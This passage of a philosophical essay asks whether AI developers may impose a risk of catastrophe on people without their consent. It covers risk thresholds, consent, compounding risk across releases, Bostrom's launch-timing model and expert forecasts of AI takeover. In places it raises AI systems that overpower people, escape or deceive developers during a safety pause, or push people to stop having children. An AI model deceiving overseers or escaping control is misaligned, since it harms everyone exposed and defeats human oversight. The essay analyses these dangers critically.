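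Suppose the threshold is 10% and each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The risk of each shot is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you must not shoot both. If you could kill both with a single bullet, the threshold would seem to forbid that shot but allow you to kill them with two separate shots.

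Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle. If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it should be right to do both. The principle does not apply when the rightness of one act depends on whether you do the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, it is right to cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one uncut. The skiers do not interact in this way, so the principle applies to them.

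Huemer objects that applying the threshold to the total risk from everything a person does would rule out criminal courts. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of their innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. It is also unclear whose risks to add up. If every jury's verdicts count, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If only a juror's own verdicts count, someone who once helped convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence in a later trial than a first-time juror hearing the same case.

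Another repair applies the threshold separately to each person at risk. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. As with the chemical in McCarthy's river, the rule permits a far deadlier act if the danger is spread over enough people.

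Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately and never add up the risks. Shooting the two skiers then counts as two choices, even if you use one bullet. But if the only shot available is one bullet through both skiers, there is only one choice to judge, and its 17% risk is over the threshold. So you may kill both with a single bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

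### Weighing probability against severity

Huemer concludes that no prohibition should be absolute. If the certainty of killing an innocent person gives a reason of weight *W* against an act, then a probability *p* of killing one gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. Lazar discounts duties in the same way, which solves the puzzle of the skiers. Each shot causes 0.09 innocent deaths on average and saves ten people. Both shots together cause 0.18 and save twenty, so if one shot is worth the risk, both are.

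Lazar also points out that whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any outcome with a chance below 1%. Bad weather may be too likely to ignore, but he could split it into many precise combinations of wind and temperature, each below 1%, and ignore them all. An AI company could do the same with an AI takeover by splitting it into a thousand very unlikely scenarios. Under proportional weighing, splitting an outcome makes no difference because the parts always add up to the same total.

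Weighing seems to handle everyday risks well, such as Lazar's example of driving to the shops for chocolate. Suppose the trip has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone, and that reasons against killing are ten times as strong as reasons to save. The risk then counts as much as a one in ten million chance of failing to save a life, and many people would accept that much risk to themselves for a treat. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average, which count as 1.6 billion with the tenfold weight. Even a one in a billion chance means eight deaths on average, though a very useful product might justify that.

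But weighing a risk requires a probability. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that engineers usually calculate risk as probability times severity, yet outside textbook cases with dice and coins the probabilities are rarely known for certain. For a member of the public, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose a company calculates that its new model has a one in a million chance of causing catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the company's figure.

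Hansson adds that people are reasonably less willing to ignore remote possibilities when the stakes are high. For example, someone who has just checked a revolver may say he knows it isn't loaded but still refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

A deeper worry is that weighing abandons what made constraints attractive. Tarsney thinks it gives up most of what was distinctive about them, which is close to Decker's complaint. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Tenenbaum asks what the product of a probability and a duty would measure. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, a 30% chance of having said something false does not obviously show 30% as much disrespect. Before writing *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar had already explored in *Anton's Game* (2016) how a simple expected-value approach falls short when someone faces a series of risky decisions, where tiny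 probabilities and sunk costs raise further questions.

Tenenbaum proposes that endangering someone is a different kind of act from exposing them to a trivial risk. One possible set of rules would forbid killing, allow people to endanger others only for the sake of a very significant good, and allow them to impose trivial risks for small goods. He doesn't think we can tell which kind of act someone has done from a probability alone. He says he drives rather badly and shoots so badly that a passenger might be more likely to die riding in his car than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. He still counts only the shooting as endangering them.

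This matches how people talk, and because "endangering" is vague, nobody has to explain what changes between 27% and 28%. But Tenenbaum's distinction is little help with an unfamiliar activity, because it doesn't settle which familiar activities it resembles. Someone who thinks releasing a powerful AI model is like giving someone a lift will call the risk trivial, while someone who thinks it is like shooting will call it endangerment.

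Tenenbaum is more helpful on repeated risks. Suppose you take your dog to work, where one colleague, whom you can't identify, has a dangerous allergy to dogs. The colleague would be harmed only if the two of you got stuck in the lift together for a long time, so an occasional trip with the dog is fine. Then you become the lift attendant and ride up and down all day with the dog. Each trip is as safe as before, but sooner or later the lift will probably break down with the colleague inside. Tenenbaum concludes that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. Huemer sees this as a paradox, but Tenenbaum thinks it describes the situation correctly. He adds that once you know you will be repeating an act, you can't choose to consider each instance on its own.

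### Fair exchange and compensation

The rules so far barely address who gains from a risk, but Hansson's proposal makes this central. He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Driving seems to satisfy Hansson's rule. Motorists endanger one another to a similar degree, and nearly everyone benefits from a society with roads, even people who never learn to drive. The same goes for coughing on the bus, since every passenger sometimes has a cold. Each person is supposed to gain from these arrangements, so neither defence depends on adding up benefits across society. A factory that poisons one village so that a distant city can have cheap paint violates the rule, however many people live in the city.

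It is less clear how much unfairness the rule allows. A child who lives beside a motorway bears far more of the danger than a rich commuter does, and benefits less from the road. What the rule permits also depends heavily on how broadly one describes the system. A company might say that AI belongs to a general practice of technological progress, which has exposed people to many dangers and left most of them better off.

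AI developers can point out that they share equally in the risk of human extinction, since they would die too. But they stand to gain more money and power than other people, and they have more control over how much risk to take. Ordinary people don't impose a similar risk on them in return. Hansson's proposal might still allow a small risk if the technology would greatly benefit everyone, so we can't use the proposal to condemn developers until someone has examined what each exposed person would gain.

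Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, suggests another way of sorting risks, which gives weight to the freedom of the people who impose them. Prohibiting some kinds of risk altogether would restrict people's freedom too severely, while generally permitting others would damage people's well-being too much, so nobody may impose those without sufficient reason. To sort a risk, we ask what life would be like if everybody could take risks of that kind, and what it would be like if nobody could. We don't need to trace an exchange of benefits between each driver and each pedestrian.

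One seemingly simpler solution is to let people do risky things so long as they compensate anyone they harm, roughly as compulsory motor insurance does. Nozick considers this in the chapter where he asks how slight a risk can violate someone's rights, but he worries that people would go on fearing some harms even if they knew they would be paid for them. Compensation is also impossible for a pedestrian who has been killed or a species that has gone extinct.

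A developer could instead pay people beforehand for exposing them to the risk. Suppose people would accept a one in a million chance of death for $10. At the same rate, a 1% chance would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year. The true price would probably be higher, since many people who would take $10 for a tiny risk would not accept a 1% chance of death for any sum a company could offer. Others might say that the benefits of AI are payment enough. The dispute is then about whether people have agreed to that exchange, or would agree if asked.

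### What happens over many releases

Adding up risks is a practical problem for AI companies because they release one model after another. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson described his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02.

Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger from AI. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or perhaps higher. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

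Aaronson was describing a single bargain for a very large benefit. Häggström warns against using Aaronson's 2% figure as a limit on the extinction risk from each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström says that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

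If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. That chance is about 82% after ten releases, 50.3% after 34 and 49.3% after 35, so catastrophe becomes more likely than not at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases down to 2% would mean limiting the risk from each to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The result changes if the risks are correlated. At one extreme, a single hidden feature might make all the models deadly or all of them harmless. If there is a 2% chance that they are deadly, the total risk stays at 2% however many models come out, because surviving the first release proves that the rest are safe.

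A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the companies' methods are sound and the releases are harmless, and a 20% chance that the methods are flawed and each release has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The first release then carries a 2% risk, as before. But the total risk over 35 releases is about 20%, well below the 51% for independent risks. Every safe release makes it more likely that the methods are sound, so after 34 safe releases, the risk from the 35th is only about 0.07%.

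So a developer that appeals to correlation has to lower its risk estimates as safe releases accumulate. If it still puts the risk of the next release at 2% after taking 34 safe ones into account, it has no grounds for claiming a lower total risk. The estimates might not fall, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, and the safety of a weak model may be little evidence that a strong one is safe. A long run of safe releases is also weak evidence of low risk. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, there would still be a 49% chance of getting through 35 of them unharmed.

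It also matters whose risks we count. Suppose five companies each release seven models, and each model has an independent 2% risk of killing everyone. Each company's own models carry a total risk of about 13%, but all 35 models together are more likely than not to kill everyone. If each company has to count its rivals' releases as well, the rivals may use up all the acceptable risk before that company has released anything.

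Huemer finds this kind of result absurd for juries, but it is less absurd for AI. Different trials put different defendants at risk, and one jury's mistake doesn't make another defendant's position any worse, whereas every AI release endangers the same eight billion people. A new release is like a truck arriving at a bridge with a weight limit, which has to wait because of the trucks already on the bridge, even if its driver did nothing wrong.

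For the same reason, a limit on each person's risk works better for AI than it did in the soldier's case. The limit let him destroy a city because he could spread the danger over ten million people, each with only a 10% chance of being among the victims. Nobody can spread the risk of extinction this way, because a 2% chance of killing everyone is a 2% chance of death for each person. Huemer notes that such a limit is still problematic when several acts endanger the same individual, but thinks these cases are relatively rare. AI releases all endanger the same people, so the limit has to cover the whole series. A company planning many releases is in much the same position as the lift attendant.

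### Why driving is different

Lower risk alone doesn't explain why driving is acceptable. A single trip is much less dangerous than AI development, but if we add up the risks of every AI release, we should also add up the risks of a lifetime of exposure to traffic. In a country where one person in a hundred eventually dies on the roads, that total is 1% per person, which isn't far from Aaronson's 2%. Any limit on each person's total risk that is low enough to forbid a 1% chance of killing everyone would also forbid that country's roads.

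Steigleder's test gives a better reason for treating them differently. Banning any activity as dangerous as driving would leave most people unable to get to work, see their families or reach a hospital. Letting everyone drive leads to a steady number of deaths, terrible for the victims and their families, but the survivors can lower speed limits and build safer cars. A ban on building more capable AI would have real drawbacks, possibly including cures that come too late for some people, but nearly everyone could still live much as they do now. If anyone were allowed to take a 2% chance of killing everyone for the sake of a useful product, humanity would probably go extinct within a few dozen releases, with nobody left to correct the mistake, unless safe releases really did show that later ones were safer.

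The right description of the developers' work picks out what creates the risk, which is making systems that might be able to overpower everyone. Developers may reply that this is too narrow, because they are developing new technology and a general ban on risky new technology would have been a disaster. But the taxi driver can't justify jumping the canal by pointing out that people are allowed to drive. He could wait for the bridge to come down and then carry on driving, and a company can likewise keep selling and improving AI systems that don't pose this danger.

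There is therefore a principled difference between driving and building such systems, even though no exact probability separates them. If releasing a model had a one in 10³⁰ chance of causing catastrophe, banning it would be as unreasonable as telling people to stay indoors in case they catch a plague that ends humanity. If the chance were several percent, a company would need a special justification for releasing it, such as the agreement of the people at risk or a benefit to them large enough to make the risk worth taking.

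## Whether consent or expected benefit can make the risk permissible

A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed to it and expects to benefit. AI developers could appeal to either reason, arguing that the public has accepted the risk or that the people exposed to it have so much to gain that it is worth taking.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. But it is unclear how a company could obtain the consent of eight billion people, or whether anyone should expect it to.

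### The veto dilemma

The strictest rules about consent come from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to cruel Nazi experiments, calls the voluntary consent of a human subject "absolutely essential". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a similar idea came to dominate ordinary treatment during the 20th century, often replacing the assumption that the doctor knows best. The rule works in medicine because patients usually decide only for themselves, so one patient's refusal of an operation doesn't prevent another from having it.

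In 2006 Hansson argued that this rule doesn't carry over to projects that affect many people at once. Either everyone has a veto, and a single objector can stop a dam or an airport, or the project can go ahead and affect people who have refused. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call the second arrangement informed consent, because, in words that Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk similarly says that requiring everyone's actual consent to driving would create "a society of stalemates", since any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in her town.

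Requiring everyone's agreement is absurd for ordinary projects, and even when a project could kill everyone, an individual veto cannot be absolute. Suppose an asteroid is probably going to wipe out humanity, and a mission to deflect it has a 1% chance of making the impact certain. It would be unreasonable to let one person's refusal stop the mission.

Hansson also objects that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. Similarly, if an AI company asked the public only whether to release its latest model, nobody could vote for a different kind of AI, such as systems that help design drugs but cannot act on their own.

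### Weaker kinds of consent

The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied in 2008 that groups can still give informed consent if each person's power over the decision depends on how much they have at stake. A family that would lose its home to a dam would then have much more say than someone who dislikes how the dam would look.

Limiting the veto to people whose lives are at stake helps less with AI, because everyone's life is at stake. If that gives each person a veto, nobody can build anything that carries the risk. But a patient with a fatal disease that advanced AI might cure also has a life at stake, and so might have as strong a claim to see AI developed as others have to stop it.

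Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises much the same problem. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, finds explicit consent impracticable because nobody could ask everyone affected, and expecting them all to agree is unrealistic. People also cannot give informed consent to effects that scientists do not yet understand, and it is unclear how their consent could be voluntary if they cannot opt out. These obstacles all apply to advanced AI too.

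Wong distinguishes two roles for consent. It is supposed to make a decision legitimate, so that even people who disagree have reason to accept it, and to justify endangering a particular person. A procedure might achieve one without the other. Wong concentrates on legitimacy and warns that insisting on explicit consent presupposes one contested ideal of democracy.

One weaker kind is implied consent, which people supposedly give by acting or failing to act. Some defenders of AI companies argue that people consent to the companies' plans by using their products. The journalist Sigal Samuel replies that many users know little about AI's downsides, and that some use it only because they fear falling behind at work. She adds that someone who uses a chatbot to write a grocery list has not thereby agreed to let companies build a machine that surpasses humans at general reasoning. The argument also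 doesn't apply to people who have never used a chatbot, who would die in a catastrophe too.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi's people assume they are equally likely to end up in anyone's place, so they choose the rules with the best average outcome. They might accept a large risk of extinction if the survivors would live for centuries. Rawls's people know nothing about their chances and choose the society whose worst position is best, so the prospect of long lives for survivors would do much less to persuade them.

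The encyclopedia's entry on risk expresses doubt that such thought experiments help with real dangers, which are very different from ignorance of one's own place in society. Hypothetical consent also adds little to the developers' case if Harsanyi's people would accept the risk only because the benefits are large enough, since the benefits would then provide the justification.

### What would count as public authorisation

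Häggström's alternative is a democratic mandate. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and he says neither condition held in 2025. He wants such a mandate even if AI never threatens anyone's life, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society.

An election could authorise the risk only if a vote against it would stop the companies. The voters would also have to include the people at risk. An American election might give an American company some authority to endanger Americans, but it could hardly authorise the company to endanger people in Kenya or Indonesia. A treaty between governments would cover more of the people at risk, though many of those governments aren't accountable to voters.

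Even a worldwide vote would leave a minority who had refused the risk. Three housemates cannot make it permissible to play Russian roulette on a fourth by outvoting her. A vote on AI is different because the majority would be risking their own lives too. Democracies often take shared risks in this way, for example when they build nuclear power stations, and most people think the losing side should accept the result. In Wong's terms, the vote would make the decision legitimate. Someone who believes in a strong constraint could still say that this legitimacy doesn't fully answer the objection of a person who voted no and may die as a result.

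Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the requirement of consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. They are writing about a worsening climate crisis that governments are slow to address. As with the asteroid, the danger already exists, and the risky project is meant to reduce it. An AI developer would need to point to a similar danger, and the most obvious candidate is death from disease and old age.

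Some critics of the industry have made public support an explicit condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support. Requiring strong public support avoids the veto dilemma, since support can be strong without being unanimous, but it leaves open how to measure that support.

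Such support seems to be lacking in the United States. Samuel writes that polling shows most Americans do not want artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans. She thinks plenty of people do want narrow AI, which developers build for a specific task such as translation.

A poll is not consent, whatever its result. Respondents aren't deciding anything, and they have no authority to agree on behalf of people who weren't polled. What a poll shows also depends on its wording. If most Americans had said that they wanted AGI, this would not have shown that they accepted a 5% chance of death. Someone who is excited about AGI may never have considered the risk of extinction, and someone who opposes it because of lost jobs can still be willing to accept a small risk.

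Polls are evidence that consent is missing. A company that infers consent from people's silence or their use of its products has to explain why so many of them say they don't want AGI when asked.

### People who cannot consent

Any strict rule requiring consent runs into trouble with future people, who cannot give it. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro considers what might happen if engineers gave a powerful AI system nonconsequentialist moral rules, including one against imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Everyone who is born will suffer serious harms, such as illness and grief, and nobody consents to this before birth, so the rule seems to forbid having children. Staying childless doesn't break the rule, since people who never exist have no rights to violate. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system that accepted this reasoning might try to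 persuade people to stop reproducing, or do something worse.

He traces the argument to Seana Shiffrin (1999), among others. Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from a plane onto an island whose people are already comfortable. The gold breaks one islander's arm, but it benefits him far more than the injury harms him. She compares this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious person's arm to save them from something worse. The rescuer doesn't need consent because the injury prevents a greater harm, but the rich man does because he only provides a benefit. Since a child who is never conceived is in no danger, having a child looks more like dropping the gold than like the rescue.

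Few people who believe in a consent requirement accept that having children is wrong, and they can limit the requirement in several ways. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. He notes that most recent bioethicists base the requirement on individual autonomy. Before conception, there is nobody whose decisions the parents could override. Libertarians who base morality on self-ownership can say that creating a person need not involve using that person in a forbidden way. A contractualist can ask whether the child could later reasonably reject a principle that lets people have children, which would be difficult for someone who is glad to be alive.

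Another option is to restrict the rule to acts that make someone less safe than they would otherwise have been. This allows people to have children, since the child would not otherwise have existed and so had no safer alternative. But it doesn't excuse AI developers, because the eight billion people alive today would be safer if nobody took the risk, unless AI would protect them from something worse.

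Living young children cannot consent either, so their parents decide for them. Parents may agree to a dangerous heart operation for a sick child's sake, but they may not volunteer the child for equally dangerous research that would help only others. Only a benefit to the children themselves, if anything, could justify exposing them to the risk from AI.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates this gain only for people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

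His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would have roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases average life expectancy as long as

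(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The break-even risk is thus one minus the ratio of the years left without AI to the years left with it. It depends heavily on how many years of life AI would add. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The simple model also gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same value as next year. Bostrom considers people who care less about the distant future, and uses a discount rate of 3% a year as his middle case. With a constant death rate *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is 1/(*m* + *ρ*). This is 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, without AI and 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33 years, with it. The value with AI is now less than twice the value without it, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

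People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom models this by raising the number of years to a power below one. His middle case is 0.74, a figure from health economics research. His formulas then give the following results for launching immediately rather than never.

| How people value future years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
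| Extra years count for less and less | 93% |
| Future years lose 3% of their value annually | 44% |
| Both | 35% |

These are still very high risks, but the assumption about extra years is not very cautious. With a power of 0.74 and no discounting, someone would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining life if they survived. Bostrom himself says few people would accept a 50% chance, even with a small bonus, and many would surely refuse 40% too.

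A better life after the launch would raise the figures again. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk with both adjustments would be about 61%. But the calculation treats death as the worst outcome. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objects that a launch could also leave many people in inescapable servitude. Anyone who thinks that would be worse than death should accept less risk than the table suggests.

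### The option of waiting

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most natural alternative, waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom models this option by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting then means that some people die before the launch, but it makes the launch less likely to kill the rest.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces it by five percentage points. In Bostrom's model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so it is better to wait. At a risk of 10%, a year's wait would reduce it by only one point, which isn't worth a 2.5% chance of missing the launch. Without discounting, the balance tips at

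(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%,

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105.)

With a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is a little over nine years away, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Launching immediately gives an average of 700 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching and about 910 for waiting. Launching immediately can therefore be a serious mistake even though it is much better than never launching.

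Slower safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the same 50% risk fell by 90% a year, the best wait would be about 20 months, because so little danger would remain by then. If it fell by only 1% a year, launching immediately would be best, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement. Discounting at 3% lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven years, because the centuries to come count for less. If the quality of life after the launch also doubles, the wait shortens to about seven years.

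Bostrom's model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The rates differ because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate and the same rate of safety progress, it would be worth waiting whenever the risk was above about 6%, instead of 19%. This assumes that waiting doesn't expose people to other growing dangers, such as new biological weapons, though Bostrom thinks it might.

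In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan only works if developers can study the system without losing control of it. Someone who fears that the system could escape or deceive developers during the pause would want to stop earlier.

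He also allows for safety tests that give imperfect information, and developers launch or wait depending on the results. In his example, a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass a test 80% of the time. Developers could learn from repeated failures that a system was very dangerous, but they usually couldn't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Whether the benefit licenses the risk

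Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted for online discussion, opens with a reminder that it leaves out other important factors. Even if a launch would raise average life expectancy, developers would need a further argument to show that they may impose it on everyone.

Averages hide large differences between people. Suppose the risk is 30% and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, a person with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait about eight years. The first person would probably die during that wait, so whoever picks the date is trading one person's prospects against the other's. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier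 launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom also considers the view that people gain little from living much beyond 70. On this view, the young would have much more to lose from an early launch than the old would have to gain, and the best date would be considerably later. He rejects it because he suspects that old age seems unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He may be right, but people who hold the view can refuse a gamble with their own lives without first accepting his reasons.

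A launch could also raise average life expectancy while killing most people. Bostrom notes that one could take *x* to be the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch, instead of the chance that everyone does. The simple formula would then favour a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100, as long as the others lived another 1,400 years. If nobody knew in advance who would die, everyone's life expectancy would be higher with the launch than without it. Yet hardly anyone would think this entitled a company to go ahead, which suggests that improving everyone's prospects is not always enough to make a risk permissible.

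Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism in the same online discussion. He says the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and has a social planner decide whether and when to operate. People may want the world not to end, or want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question and doesn't claim that this part should settle it. He also discusses people's concern for their relatives, which he says can favor either waiting or going ahead, since people want both their parents and their children to live.

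Kulveit's point is serious for anyone who relies on the analogy. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would very probably save their life. Häggström gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people. Yet he finds the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances. A developer who went ahead for his benefit would be treating him against his will.

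Shiffrin's distinction gives Bostrom a better reply. Superintelligence would be like the gold falling from the plane if it only made comfortable people richer, but if it saved them from dying, it would be more like the rescue, where consent is less important. But her rescuer acts when the victim is unconscious and there is no time to ask, whereas people can refuse the risk from AI, and most are not about to die. The rescuer also causes a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, while an AI developer who hopes to save people from death risks killing them, most of them decades before they would otherwise die.

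The possibility of waiting weakens the comparison further. A heart patient may have only a few months in which to have surgery. At the present death rate, more than 90% of the people alive today would probably still be alive after a five-year delay, and they could still receive the treatments that a safer AI system made possible. For them, the benefit of launching now is getting those treatments five years earlier, not the whole 1,400 years. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing by other means would justify longer delays. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if it became clear that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence.

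But a delay would be fatal for a person with terminal cancer whom superintelligence could have cured, and nobody has asked for that person's consent to the delay either. Each year 62 million people die, although even a successful launch would not prevent all of those deaths immediately. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the people now alive on average. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. If safety research had stalled, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

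A consequentialist who cared only about people now alive could stop at that comparison. A defender of the constraint would also ask what the dying may demand of everyone else. (Whether a pause harms them or only fails to help them is a separate question.) Someone with kidney failure may not force a stranger to give up a kidney, even though the operation is very unlikely to kill the donor. The donor gains nothing, whereas a healthy child might gain centuries of life from superintelligence. But the child would almost certainly survive a ten-year wait for it, so the reason for taking the risk now would mostly be to save other people.

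## How much forecasting the case against AI developers needs

Bostrom's calculations assume a level of risk and a rate at which safety research lowers it, and nobody has measured either. A critic who appeals to a duty not to impose risk needs fewer figures, but still needs some. Three forecasts are easy to confuse: the chance that an AI system kills or disempowers people now alive, the amount by which restraint would change that chance, and the total value of the far future.

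Critics who appeal to a duty not to impose risk don't need a long-run forecast. One may expect humanity's descendants to flourish for a million years and another may expect them to fill the galaxy with factory farms, but both can condemn a developer who takes a 5% chance of killing everyone alive today.

They still need the near-term risk estimate, because neither would have much to condemn if the chance were one in a trillion.

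It is less clear whether critics of AI developers need to know what restraint would achieve. Imposing a risk means raising other people's chance of harm above what it would otherwise have been. That comparison is easy for a lone inventor with a doomsday machine, because the machine endangers nobody if he never builds it. But a company with four rivals working on similar systems can't be sure that anybody would be safer if it stopped.

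### What people have estimated

Several AI researchers gave public warnings in the autumn of 2026. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the rush to superintelligence was gambling with people's lives. According to BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of such an event within the next decade at more than 10%. *Forbes Australia* reported that in November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

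Coxon and Hubinger warned of everyone dying, while Christiano warned of a takeover, which some or all people might survive. Only Hubinger gave a number, and Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

Other people put the risk lower. In September an interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI companies who writes as So8res, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That phrase doesn't specify what would go wrong or by when, and someone who accepted the 10 to 25% range Amodei gave in 2023 might still use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human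 extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

The gap between 3% and 10% is larger than it looks because the periods differ. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 3% over 75 years is about 0.04% a year, roughly 25 times less. But if the forecasters expected most of the risk to come in the next ten years, they disagree with Hubinger much less.

Saeri and colleagues also surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons and letting them revise their answers. Assuming nobody added new safeguards, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. One very expensive cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone,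 so we can't treat 21.5% as the chance of mass death.

The experts gave each of the 24 risks in the survey more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical safeguards in place. This may be partly because few survey respondents write down a probability as low as one in 10,000. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

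That caution applies to all these estimates. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Surveys of specialists may overstate the risk because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, while people whose wealth depends on AI companies have a motive to understate it. Hubinger's estimate is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for his employer, but he could still be wrong. The estimates give us good reason to take the danger seriously, but we can't use them to tell reliably whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

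They also cover the whole industry over several years, while a duty not to impose risk applies to each company's own acts. If five companies contributed equally and independently to a 10% risk, each would impose a risk of about 2%. A company that builds weaker models than its rivals might impose far less.

### Doing without an agreed number

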